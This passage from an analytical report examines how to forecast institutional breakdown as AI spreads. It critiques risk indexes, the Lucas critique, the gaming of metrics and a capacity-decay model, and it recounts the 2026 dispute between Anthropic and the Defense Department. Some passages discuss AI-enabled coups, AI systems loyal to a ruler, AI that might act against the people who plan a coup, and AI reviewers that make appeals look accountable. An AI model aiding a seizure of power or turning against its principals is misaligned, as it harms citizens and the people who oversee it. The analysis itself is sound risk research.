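When the scores were added, Libya's better public services made up for its worse human rights, but they didn't prevent a civil war. Picking out the first three rows as more important would prove nothing now, because we know what happened. But someone who looked at the separate scores in 2010 could at least have asked whether those rows mattered more.

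Adding indicators together can also count the same problem several times. ACLED, which records political violence, points out that fragility indexes often include overlapping indicators. Suppose a police crackdown raises a country's scores for human rights, legitimacy, the security forces and group grievances. Crackdowns then affect four of the index's twelve indicators, although nobody decided to give them that much weight. According to a critique on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, the index also partly uses violence to predict violence. Vreeland made a similar objection to the use of factionalism in the Task Force's model.

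### The CORDA index

In 2026 CORDA, a student group that runs a fellowship on AI and democracy, published a pilot index of how vulnerable 27 countries are to democratic backsliding that AI makes worse. The index has five "drivers": economic inequality, the information environment, splits among elites, the state's capacity to regulate AI, and polarisation. These drivers draw on 29 AI-specific indicators and 88 others. A higher score means less vulnerability. Denmark scored highest, at 86.2, and China lowest, at 28.6.

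The developers call this an early pilot and ask for criticism. The ranking hardly changed when they tried other ways of filling data gaps, scaling and weighting, but it did change when they used a different kind of average to combine the drivers. New Zealand ranks 10th with the arithmetic mean and 19th, in the bottom third, with the geometric mean.

For drivers x₁ to x₅, the two averages are

Arithmetic mean = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅) ÷ 5

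Geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄ × x₅)^(1/5)

Two invented countries show the difference:

| | Driver scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 70, 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Country B | 90, 90, 90, 60, 20 | 70 | 61 |

With the arithmetic mean, an extra point on any driver adds 0.2 to the overall score. With the geometric mean, raising Country B's weakest driver from 20 to 21 adds 0.6, while raising one of its strongest from 90 to 91 adds only 0.14. Switching to the geometric mean therefore lowers a country with uneven scores relative to countries with more even ones, and New Zealand's scores were uneven because its polarisation score was relatively weak.

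The developers chose the arithmetic mean for simplicity and acknowledge that it lets strong drivers compensate for weak ones. Within a single agency this is often wrong, since skilled staff and a large budget don't help it inspect a model it has no right to see. For drivers as broad as inequality and polarisation, it's harder to say whether one can compensate for another. Good courts might limit the damage from polarisation, but polarised parties might also pack the courts. If each driver is a separate route to breakdown, averaging is unsuitable. The index would instead need to estimate the chance that at least one route leads to a breakdown, and driver scores aren't probabilities.

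The choice of average could affect which countries receive help. A foundation that wanted to help the most vulnerable third of these countries would include New Zealand under one average but not the other.

Polarisation scores span only 32 points, compared with about 60 for each of the other drivers, so polarisation does less to separate countries than its equal weight suggests. Its indicators also correlate less strongly, which may mean that they measure several things. But strong correlation wouldn't prove that the indicators were good, because ten copies of one indicator would correlate perfectly.

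When a country has no data for an indicator, the CORDA index leaves that indicator out of the country's score. This has the same effect as filling the gap with the country's average on its other indicators. A government that hides only its worst figures would therefore get a better score than if it published them.

### Do democracies rank high because of what the index includes?

The top ten countries in the CORDA index are all liberal democracies. The developers' suggestion that resilient institutions may protect these countries from AI's effects is plausible, but the ranking is weak evidence for it because the 88 indicators that aren't about AI measure the health of a democracy. The developers included them so that authoritarian states would lose more points than democracies at the same level of AI capability. They based this choice on conversations with a researcher whose unpublished work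 found that weaker AI can create these risks in authoritarian regimes than in democracies.

Suppose all 117 indicators counted equally. A country that averaged 90 on the democracy indicators and 50 on the AI ones would score about 80, while a country that averaged 40 and 80 would score about 50. The first country would rank far higher although it was much less prepared for AI. The real index averages by driver, so the effect may be larger or smaller. The developers could measure it by publishing a second ranking that uses only the 29 AI indicators.

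China's position also shows that the score mixes two outcomes. China has very little democracy left to lose, so its score can't mainly reflect the danger of losing it. The developers also count AI that helps an existing autocracy tighten its hold. This harm differs from a democracy's decline, and the same trait could make one less likely and the other more likely. For example, a strong, united state may be better able to regulate AI companies but also to use AI against its citizens.

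The index's developers do not report testing it against outcomes. They argue against waiting for AI to damage democracies before measuring the risk, because the damage may be harder to reverse than in the past. This is a fair reason to publish early, but without such a test, nobody knows whether a country scoring 50 is in more danger than one scoring 70.

Such a test would also be slow. At the usual rate, 27 countries would take about twenty years to produce ten drops in V-Dem's categories. The developers could test part of the index sooner by rebuilding it with data from 2015 and checking whether it predicted later declines better than V-Dem's scores did. That would mostly test the democracy indicators, because AI could do little in 2015.

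The pilot also misses an important danger, because its measure of state capacity covers a government's ability to regulate AI but not the government's own use of it. A head of state who replaced officials with AI systems loyal to him could remove a major obstacle to an AI-enabled coup, and the country's score might not change. The developers acknowledge the gap and plan to work on it, but someone who sees only the total won't know about it.

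### Can an AI company run out of something it needs?

Multiplication makes more sense when every part is essential. Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio (2025), in *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry*, propose an AI Industrial Vulnerability Index, which measures how easily a shortage could stop companies from building leading AI models. It covers computing, energy, capital, talent and data. Chips are useless without electricity, and electricity can't replace chips. The idea comes from the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, which takes its name from the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The formula is

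Index = 1 − (1 − V₁)^α₁ × (1 − V₂)^α₂ × … × (1 − V₅)^α₅

where each V is the vulnerability of one input, from 0 to 1, and the α's are weights that add up to 1. This is one minus a weighted geometric mean of the inputs' strengths.

The index is 0.82 with weights that favour computing (0.40) and energy (0.30), and 0.55 with equal weights. Putting the published input scores into the published formula gives 0.81 and 0.59, so there is probably a mistake somewhere. Either way, the result depends heavily on the weights. When Pirrone and colleagues simulated errors of up to 20% in the data, the 95% interval for the weighted version was 0.76 to 0.87. The equal-weights result is far outside that interval, which doesn't include uncertainty about the weights. An AI model suggested the unequal weights, under the researchers' supervision.

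The researchers dropped two measures that they had little confidence in. One of them, which concerned the energy efficiency of chips, was the only thing keeping energy's vulnerability at 0.9 instead of 1. Without it, energy's strength became zero, which made the whole product zero and raised the index to its maximum of 1.00. The researchers concluded that this strengthens their finding, but it looks more like a problem with the formula. An index of 1.00 should mean that nobody can build these models, and companies have released many since the data ended in November 2025.

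The energy scores reached their maximum partly because of how the researchers scaled them. They compared the growth of AI's energy use, 15% a year, with the growth of world energy production, 4%, and gave any ratio above 1 the worst possible score. But AI starts from a small base. If it used 1% of the world's energy, 15% growth would require an extra 0.15% of current production, while production grew by 4%. Local grids could still run short, but this comparison can't show where.

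Even a sound index would be hard to use in a forecast of institutional breakdown, because a high score could indicate either higher or lower risk. For example, a power shortage that stopped AI companies would hurt a ministry that depended on them, but it would also slow the growth of dangerous capabilities.

### Measuring power without a total

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes an index to measure who can influence whom. The index has no scores yet. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues treat power as a relationship, so a technology company may have a lot of power over its users and much less over a government. They think a single figure for the company's "total power" would be futile.

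They would instead describe each relationship by what resources one side has, how it can use them, which of the other side's actions it can affect and by how much, and what each side would lose from the attempt and from compliance. In Australia's 2021 dispute with Google, for example, the resource was Google's search service, which it could threaten to withdraw, and the action it wanted to affect was a law. If Google had withdrawn the service, it would have lost its Australian revenue and Australians would have lost their usual search engine, and a market share doesn't measure either loss.

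Describing each power relationship separately is much more informative than a ranking, but also much more work. Four groups (technology companies, governments, academia and civil society) have twelve relationships between them, because A's power over B differs from B's power over A. Describing six features of each relationship takes 72 entries, and splitting the groups into particular companies and agencies would add many more. Kim and colleagues would use the Delphi method to choose the indicators, partly because its anonymity stops powerful participants from dominating the discussion. They would publish power profiles, separate assessments of each relationship, and a written report.

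### When is an index worth having?

Kim and colleagues also make a good case for indexes. A short, comparable measure can get the attention of people who will never read a table with 72 entries. They cite the Human Development Index, which helped broaden economic policy beyond income and growth. They also argue that measuring power makes it easier to challenge, because the public can't hold anyone to account for something that nobody has described. Messner, who runs the Fragile States Index, has said that some governments set up parliamentary committees to examine their results and look for ways to improve. He isn't a neutral source, but a list of twelve separate problems would probably have led fewer governments to do this.

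Indicators can attract attention without being added into a single total, though. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, collects 155 indicators but deliberately produces no overall democracy score (*Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology*, 2026). Its *Annex A. Rankings* (2025) ranks countries separately on representation, rights, rule of law and participation, and gives the uncertainty around each score. A low rank for the rule of law can still embarrass a government and show it what to fix.

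Forecasters could use the same approach for AI by publishing separate scores for an institution's staffing, access, legal powers and dependence on suppliers. If a newspaper wants a single ranking, the index's publisher could give each country's range of ranks under reasonable ways of building the index. New Zealand would then be "between 10th and 19th", which is less newsworthy than a single rank but more honest about the uncertainty.

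## Would patterns from past breakdowns still hold once AI changes institutions?

The arguments about gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups both start from the fact that rulers have needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Researchers built every model of state failure on data from periods when this was true. If AI can replace these people, a measure that used to indicate a low risk of state failure may no longer do so. This is a more serious problem for structural forecasting than a shortage of cases, because more data from the same periods wouldn't fix it.

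### When rulers no longer need people

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, combines the military and economic sides of the objection. Mature democracies almost never have coups, but that may change once a small group can use AI instead of relying on people to cooperate. Strikes would also lose their force, because AI could do the strikers' work.

The political scientist Adam Przeworski noted that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 had ever fallen. Whether wealth will still protect democracies once AI changes institutions depends on why it has protected them so far. If the reason is that rich economies run on skilled workers who can refuse to work, the protection ends when AI does their jobs. The protection may last if it comes instead from good courts, which rich countries have had the time and money to build. Most rich countries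 have had both skilled workers and good courts, so it is hard to tell from the historical record which explanation is right.

Oil states are a partial exception. Several became rich without needing many taxpayers, and most aren't democracies, which supports the objection. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions in place before the money arrives can survive it. Norway's government still needed Norwegians as soldiers and officials, though.

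80,000 Hours also gives reasons why power might stay spread out. Voters, journalists and civil society hold some power today and will fight to keep it if they understand what is happening. AI may turn out less capable than people fear. Someone planning a coup may hesitate to use AI that could act against them.

A further reply is that somebody still has to command the AI. A legislature could require several bodies to approve any use of military AI inside the country, and developers could train the systems to refuse illegal orders. A ministry with independent suppliers could also use one developer's model to check another's. But somebody has to set up these checks in advance, whereas soldiers could always refuse an order without anyone having designed them to.

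The two positions imply different things about which indicators will keep working:

| Indicator | If AI replaces the people rulers needed | If legal checks and divided control still work |
|---|---|---|
| National income, infant mortality | Loses most of its value | Keeps some, as a sign of competent government |
| Loyalty of soldiers and officials | Loses its value | Matters less than who can command military AI |
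| Whether the government obeys its courts | Loses value, because rulers can ignore a court without needing anyone's help | Keeps its value |
| Share of revenue from taxes on people's work | Gains value, since a fall is a warning | Gains a little |
| Number of independent AI suppliers | Has little value if one developer gets far ahead | Gains value |
| Backlogs and spare capacity | Keeps its value for overload, but not for coups | Keeps its value for overload, but not for coups |

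The sides agree that soldiers' loyalty will matter less than it did. They also agree that a backlog grows in the same way whether people or machines write the complaints, so indicators of overload should transfer best. Indicators of a seizure of power are the most doubtful. These conclusions are inferences from the arguments, and nobody has tested them.

### The Lucas critique

Economists have argued about a similar problem since 1976, when Robert Lucas criticised the way they used statistical models to choose policies. His target included the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. Here is a simple version, with invented numbers:

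Unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

If people expect 2% inflation and it comes in at 4%, unemployment falls from 5% to 4%. After years of such data, a government might conclude that it can hold unemployment at 4% by keeping inflation at 4% permanently. But people would come to expect 4% inflation, so it would no longer exceed their expectations, and unemployment would return to 5%. The forecast would fail despite accurate data because people would change their behaviour in response to the new policy.

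The Lucas critique applies here, because relationships estimated under one set of rules can change when the rules do. Lucas thought a model could make good short-term forecasts and still be useless for judging a new policy. AI would change the rules in a broader sense, by altering both what people expect and whose cooperation a ruler needs.

Economists disagree about how much the Lucas critique matters in practice. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) contrasts two answers. Rudebusch found in 2005 that the critique had only "a modest empirical importance" for models of monetary policy. Lindé had argued in 2001 that a standard test can't detect the problem in small samples, so failing to find it is weak evidence that it is absent.

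Whether past patterns still hold probably depends most on the size of the change. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument by Leeper, Sims and Zha that people take a long time to notice a modest change in policy, so the old relationships remain usable for a while. By analogy, a model built on past data might still work for a ministry that uses AI to draft letters, but it would be much riskier to trust it after the ministry had replaced half its officials with AI.

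It also matters whether a change pushes a system into unfamiliar conditions. Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, trained neural networks to predict simulated economies. Under conditions like those in the training data, their errors were between about 0.004 and 0.08 on a standardised scale. After extreme shocks, the errors of the most flexible networks rose to between 3 and 4. When Xu changed the government's policy rule, the networks did badly if the new rule pushed the economy into states absent from the training data, but fairly well if it kept the economy within a narrower range. Xu concludes that forecasters should test models on unfamiliar conditions, because testing them on familiar ones measures the wrong thing.

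Xu could also repair much of the damage by training the networks on simulated data from rare states and other policy rules. The theory behind those simulations was certain to be correct, because it had also generated the test data. Forecasters of institutional breakdown can't do the same yet, because nobody has a theory of institutions good enough to simulate a government run by AI.

Forecasters can at least check whether a relationship has already changed. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) describes tests for abrupt breaks in a statistical relationship. Researchers sometimes tie such a test to a particular event, which for an agency could be the month it adopted AI. But when outcomes are rare, these tests take a long time to detect a change. If breakdown used to follow 7% of an indicator's flags and the base rate is 2%, then 50 new flags would on average produce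 3.5 breakdowns if the indicator still works and one if it has become useless. Even a working indicator would produce one or none about 13% of the time.

### Gaming, and warnings that work

Forecasts can also change behaviour, especially if the forecaster publishes the indicators. An index might count AI inspectors because, in the past, agencies with more inspectors found more problems. If a ministry with ten inspectors then gave 30 clerks the same title, its score would rise, but it would find no more problems. The old relationship held partly because nobody had a reason to inflate the count. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

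Procedures are as easy to fake as headcounts. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, imagines a public register where people can contest decisions made by AI. Citizens see that their objections are logged and reviewed, so the system looks accountable, but they don't notice that the reviewers are also AI systems and that almost no objection succeeds. An index that checked only whether an appeals channel existed would record an improvement. It would be better to count how many appeals change the decision, and to submit some test appeals that ought to succeed.

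Some responses to an index are real improvements. For example, a ministry embarrassed by its score may hire inspectors. Planting errors in the files and counting how many the staff catch would distinguish real improvements from changes that only raise the score, because the easiest way to do well on an unannounced test is to be good at the job. Forecasters could also keep some indicators secret, but then outsiders couldn't check the forecasts.

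A successful warning causes a different problem. Imagine a model that flags 100 of 1,000 agencies, and a government that helps every flagged agency and thereby prevents nine in ten of their breakdowns:

| | Agencies | Breakdowns if nobody helps | Breakdowns with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 9 | 9 |

If the government doesn't help the flagged agencies, they break down ten times as often as the others, and the model's lift is 5.3. If it does help them, both groups break down at a rate of 1% and the lift is 1, the same as random guessing. The model therefore appears less accurate the more effectively the government responds. Someone who builds the next model on these data will conclude that the warning signs are harmless, and if the government then stops helping, the breakdowns will return.

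The Phillips curve, the measured link between unemployment and inflation, may have weakened because central banks changed how they responded to the economy. *Seventy Years* reports this as one interpretation, by McLeay and Tenreyro. Similarly, some credit booms that were counted as false alarms may have been crises that officials averted. If so, the true precision of those warnings was higher than it looks.

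Forecasters can't simply assume that a warning prevented a breakdown, or they could excuse every forecast that didn't come true. People still argue about whether the millennium bug was an averted disaster or an exaggerated one, because engineers repaired so much software before 1 January 2000. Forecasters therefore need to record what anyone did after each warning, and when. If there is only enough money to help half of the flagged agencies, choosing them by lottery would be fair and would also test the model. In the example, about five of the 50 agencies without help would break down, compared with one or none of the 50 with it. Few people would accept a lottery if the risk were a coup, so this works only for milder failures.

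### Does oversight capacity shrink by 8% a year?

Sahoo's paper is also a rare attempt to quantify how AI might weaken institutions. It is set around 2049, after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). Sahoo argues that AI systems that amplify whatever gets attention will worsen "policy myopia", which means attending to visible crises while neglecting slow, structural risks. Sahoo also argues that human deliberation will come to seem slow and expensive, and that institutions will hand over more decisions to AI and forget how to make them.

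The model tracks C, an institution's capacity to contest and change what AI recommends. In slightly simpler notation, each year

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ × (1 − δDₜ − αUₜ)

D is the share of decisions that AI makes without human deliberation, and U is 1 if the institution's own capacity goes unused and 0 if not. Sahoo sets δ, the loss from delegation, at 8% a year and α, the loss from disuse, at 9%. An institution that delegated everything and never used its own judgement would therefore lose 17% of its capacity a year, and half of it in less than four years. As capacity falls, the institution delegates more.

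Below some threshold, Sahoo argues, rebuilding becomes unaffordable. The time it takes to get there depends heavily on the rates:

| δ | α | Years to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 40–50 |
| 8% | 9% | 15–20 |
| 15% | 15% | 8–12 |

The equation guarantees that every version will reach the threshold, a result Sahoo finds reassuring. It has no term for hiring, training or practice, so capacity can never rise, and if delegation continues, capacity must eventually fall below any threshold. The sensitivity test therefore varies how fast capacity declines without testing whether it declines at all. Sahoo also reports that capacity would recover under a full set of reforms, but this equation can't produce a recovery.

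Researchers who measure forgetting in companies normally include the missing term. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, give the usual formula for a worker's experience:

eₜ = λeₜ₋₁ + φₜ

Here λ is the share of old experience that remains useful each year and φ is the new experience gained. With Sahoo's 8% annual loss, λ is 0.92. If workers stopped practising altogether, their experience would fall to 43% of its original level in ten years and continue towards zero. If AI took over half of their practice, their experience would fall to 72% in ten years and level off at 50%. That could still be a serious loss, but its size depends on how much practice people keep, which an agency can control.

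The 8% has weak foundations as well. Several of the sources that Sahoo cites for the two rates don't appear to support them:

- Sahoo cites Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, for a 10–15% monthly fall in people's ability to correct AI. The experiment was an online game in which players decided when to trust an AI called Marvin, and they got better at it as they played.
- For a monthly loss of 10–20% in complex skills, the source is Lewandowsky, Oberauer and Brown (2009), in *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, who argue against the idea that time alone causes forgetting. They studied short-term memory, which is a long way from professional expertise.
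- Argote and Miron-Spektor's *Organizational Learning* (2011), cited for losses of 5–15% when manufacturers outsource work, presents a theoretical framework.
- A figure for losses when important roles change hands comes from Leggett, in *Feeding the Beast*, which argues that capitalist markets may already be a dangerous superintelligence.
- A 1989 book supposedly tracked the privatisation of British prisons and found an 8% annual loss. Britain's first privately run prison opened in 1992.

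Sahoo also treats the monthly losses of 10–15% as if they implied yearly losses of about the same size. Losing 10% a month compounds to 72% a year, and 15% a month to 86%. If the monthly figures were right, 8% a year would be far too low.

Better evidence on forgetting is mixed. In an often-cited case, earlier researchers found that shipyards building Liberty ships, American cargo vessels of the Second World War, forgot quickly. Thompson (2007) returned to the archives for *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* and found that the rate was much lower and "may well be zero". The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes a study of two aircraft makers whose costs rose slightly around strikes and then quickly returned to normal. Supervisors had stayed at work and filled in on the production line, which may have preserved the knowledge.

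David and Brachet found forgetting among ambulance companies in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. Staff turnover accounted for twice as much of it as the fading of individual skills. This suggests that an oversight body may lose more when experienced inspectors leave than when those who stay get out of practice.

None of these studies involves AI, whose effect on institutional capacity could be better or worse than that of a strike or an outsourcing contract. Gerlach and Lange (2026), in *Fading Memories*, argue that older, rule-based software helped organisations preserve knowledge, while machine learning brings new risks because it depends on historical data. Forecasters shouldn't treat the 8% as a measurement, but they could reasonably use a range of rates for capacity loss that includes zero.

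Sahoo's empirical test doesn't adequately support the argument. Sahoo classifies part of the US federal budget as prevention and finds that it fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation. Sahoo describes the first figure as about 86% of total federal spending, but the true share would be around 5%. Perhaps 86% is prevention's share of prevention and crisis spending combined. Even if the decline is real, almost all of it happened before governments delegated much to AI. Sahoo acknowledges that one country's budget isn't enough and calls for more than 30 years of data from at least ten organisations.

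The proposed proxies for lost capacity are more useful than the rate, provided that forecasters consider what else could move them:

| Proxy | Another reason it might change |
|---|---|
| People take longer to decide, relative to AI | AI gets faster and people stay the same |
| Experts in prevention roles leave sooner | Other employers pay more |
| Institutions coordinate less without AI | AI is a convenient way to share documents |
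| People challenge AI's recommendations less often | AI makes fewer mistakes |
| Policy drifts from what the public has endorsed | A new government has different aims |

Staff tenure looks like the best of these, because agencies already have the records and the ambulance study supports it. The rate of challenges would be much more informative alongside the share of planted errors that staff catch.

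### What could forecasters test before a catastrophe?

Forecasters could start by testing indicators on smaller failures, which are more common, rather than waiting for a dozen AI-enabled coups. If one agency in 50 broke down in a given period but one in five abandoned a duty or let its backlog double, there would be ten times as many events to learn from. But small failures may have different causes from large ones. The Oslo researchers' conflict model, for example, predicted minor conflicts less well than major ones, so forecasters should check whether the same indicators predict both mild and severe failures.

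Near misses are informative because they show which safeguard stopped the damage, as when a spam filter caught the false murder tip in Philadelphia. Suppose an agency has three independent checks and each stops 90% of bad decisions. Of every 1,000 bad decisions, the last check stops nine and one gets through. Now suppose the agency uses the same AI model for all three checks, so they all miss the same bad decisions. Near misses at the last check would fall to zero, even though 100 bad decisions would now get through instead of one. Forecasters therefore need to record how the checks work as well as how often they catch something. A rise in near misses can also be good news, if it means that staff have started reporting them.

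Agencies will adopt AI in different years, which allows the most direct test of whether old patterns still hold. A forecaster could build a model on agencies that haven't yet adopted AI, then test it over the same years on agencies that have since adopted it and agencies that still haven't. AI would be a likely reason if the model did worse only on the adopters, but if it did worse on both groups, something else would have changed.

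The same comparison can estimate AI's effect on a single measure. If early adopters' staff go from catching 80% of planted errors to 70%, while late adopters' go from 78% to 75%, the estimated effect is a fall of seven percentage points:

(70 − 80) − (75 − 78) = −7

This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, which would be false if struggling agencies adopted it first. A government could avoid the problem by randomizing the order in which agencies adopt AI.

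Software companies may show the effects sooner than governments. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, recommends watching the software sector because it adopted AI early and keeps detailed records of its work. Like Šucha, Rohde expects AI's output to hide the loss of skill, and predicts that managers will therefore hire fewer juniors and discover the consequences only when something unusual goes wrong. The paper is conceptual and presents no new data, but its prediction can be tested. If it is right, the companies that cut junior hiring most should later take longer to recover from unfamiliar failures, even if they produce as much code as before.

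Earlier communication technologies could serve as out-of-sample tests. The printing press helped shift power from the church to city merchants, as 80,000 Hours notes, but there is little data on institutions from that time. Television, mobile phones and social media are more practical cases. A researcher could build a model on data from before mobile phones became common in each country, then test it on later years. The Task Force model has performed worse in recent years, which offers a rough version of this test, though phones are only one of several possible explanations.

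A model that passed might still fail with AI, because phones helped people organise but didn't replace soldiers or officials. The closest past cases to AI replacing them may be rulers who depended less than usual on their own citizens. In March 2011, for example, Bahrain's government brought in forces from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates while it suppressed mass protests. If courts and legislatures restrained such rulers about as well as they restrained others, the reply to the objection would look stronger. However, foreign troops still take orders from their own government, whereas a ruler might have sole control of an AI.

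### Capability forecasts have a similar gap

Forecasters who give up on structural indicators for these reasons still face the problem, because they must estimate harm from test scores. In biology, for example, AI greatly improved novices' performance on computer-based tasks, but those gains didn't clearly carry over to the laboratory trial.

People can also misjudge how AI affects their work. Rohde describes METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced programmers working on their own large projects were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. AI has improved so much since then that the 19% figure is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to distrust forecasts that rely on users' impressions of how much AI helps them.

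Past relationships between AI models' test scores and harm can break down, just as those between infant mortality and civil war can. Developers may game a published test by training models to do well on it. Defenders also get better AI, so the same score may indicate less danger a year later. To estimate the probability that a bank will fail from a model's cybersecurity score, a forecaster has to assume how many attacks the bank's staff and software will stop, using data from past attacks.

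## How can structural indicators and actor-level signals be combined in one forecast?

Structural indicators are better at identifying which institutions are in danger, while actor-level signals can show that the danger has recently grown. A forecaster can therefore use structural indicators to set a starting probability and adjust it with each signal. The calculation is simple, but it is hard to know how often a signal also appears when no breakdown follows.

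### Updating a starting probability

Bayes' rule gives the new probability once a signal has appeared. It is the formula for precision again, with the institution's own starting probability in place of the base rate:

New probability = (p × s) ÷ [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

Here p is the starting probability, s is the signal's sensitivity, and f is the share of other cases in which it appears anyway.

Suppose the signal is a minister publicly threatening the head of an oversight body. In this invented example, such threats come before 60% of breakdowns and also occur in 5% of other cases. If a body's structural indicators put its risk at 2%, a threat raises it to about 20%:

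(0.02 × 0.6) ÷ (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.012 ÷ 0.061 ≈ 0.20

For a better-protected body that starts with a 0.5% risk, the same threat raises the risk to only about 6%. Someone who tracked only threats would judge the two cases equally risky.

That calculation assumes ministers threaten weak and strong bodies equally often when no breakdown follows. They may threaten weak ones more often because they face no consequences for it. If threats occur in 15% of the fragile bodies' cases without a breakdown, the 2% rises to only about 7.5%, hardly more than the 6% for the well-protected body. The forecaster therefore needs a separate f for fragile institutions, which is fairly easy to estimate because there are plenty of years without breakdowns to count.

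The value of s is much less certain. If threats preceded 12 of 20 known breakdowns, the true share could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, which would put the first body's risk after a threat between 13% and 25%. Nobody has even 20 cases of AI-enabled breakdown, so forecasters have to estimate s from judgement or from older kinds of breakdown.

A year without a threat is also evidence, and with the original numbers it lowers the probability of breakdown from 2% to about 0.9%. But if only one breakdown in ten is preceded by a threat, as might be true of a coup that needs few human recruits, a year without one lowers the probability only to 1.9%.

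### A model with an interaction

A statistician would rather estimate all of this from data at once, with a logistic model:

log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = a + b × S + c × A + d × S × A

S is 1 for a fragile institution and 0 for a robust one, and A is 1 if the signal has appeared. The last term is the interaction between them, with coefficient d. If d is zero, the signal multiplies the odds of breakdown by the same factor in both kinds of institution. If d is negative, that factor is smaller in fragile institutions, as it would be if ministers there routinely made threats.

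Twenty onsets a decade are too few to estimate d. Imagine 100 institutions over ten years, half of them fragile:

| | Breakdown | No breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile, signal | 10 | 73 |
| Fragile, no signal | 6 | 411 |
| Robust, signal | 2 | 25 |
| Robust, no signal | 2 | 471 |

The signal multiplies the odds of breakdown by about 9 in fragile institutions and 19 in robust ones, so it looks half as informative in the fragile ones. But the figure for robust institutions comes from four breakdowns, two of which the signal preceded. If it had preceded three, it would look a sixth as informative in fragile institutions. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two multipliers runs from a twentieth to almost five, so the data can't show whether d is positive or negative. A researcher would need about 430 breakdowns, or more than two centuries of data at this rate, to have an 80% chance of telling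 a true halving from no difference.

With so few cases, it is safer to leave the interaction out, or to hold d close to zero unless there is strong evidence that it is not. Including milder failures would add useful cases if they have the same causes. The coefficient c may also be small, since adding event counts to a good structural model of civil war improved it only modestly and inconsistently. Bayes' rule with hand-picked numbers is no more accurate than the logistic model here, but anyone can see which numbers the forecaster guessed and try others.

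### When is a forecast high enough to act on?

Suppose a measure costs C and would avert a loss of L if the breakdown were coming. Acting costs C either way and saves L with probability p, so it pays on average when p × L is more than C, or

p > C ÷ L

Here are three measures that a government might take to protect an oversight body, with invented figures:

| Measure | Cost | Loss averted | Act above |
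|---|---|---|---|
| Store copies of its records where ministers can't delete them | $0.1 million | $20 million | 0.5% |
| Pay a second AI supplier to stand by | $2 million | $40 million | 5% |
| Hand its powers to a court for a year | $30 million | $60 million | 50% |

A forecast of either 20% or 7.5% justifies the copies and the second supplier, but not the transfer of powers. The dispute about how often fragile bodies receive threats therefore doesn't change what this government should do, and the government shouldn't spend a month on it. The dispute would matter if some measure had a threshold between the two forecasts, such as 10%.

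C should include harm as well as money, such as the damage to public trust if a court takes over a body that was in no danger. L should allow for measures that may fail. If the second supplier would work only half the time, its threshold doubles to 10%, which lies between 7.5% and 20%, so the choice between those two figures then matters.

### The Anthropic dispute as a test case

On 24 February 2026, the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic three days to drop its last two restrictions on military use of Claude. These banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened one of two responses if the company refused. He would either declare it a supply-chain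 risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security, or invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat it as essential to national security and let him compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Eight agencies besides the Defense Department formally ended their use, most within hours. Hegseth then designated the company a risk under two different laws, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. They reached opposite results:

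| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that the law covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it fails |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Hearing before the decision | Required | Could come afterwards |
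| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation stands |

The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court applied a broader law and had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco court's reading of the narrower one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the broader law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

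The courts disagree about motive. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin pointed out that, the day after the designation, a senior defense official emailed Anthropic about a new contract to say "I think we are very close here". She also found that Anthropic can't alter or switch off a model once the department has it. Katsas replied that the department will need new versions, which Anthropic trains. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that he worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

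Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case and was still waiting for an answer on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Estimating a probability from those reversals also requires knowing how many such rulings the full court left alone. The government was expected to appeal against the San Francisco ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). For now the Defense Department can exclude Claude, but the ban on other agencies using it and the boycott by contractors remain blocked.

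### What a forecaster can learn from the dispute

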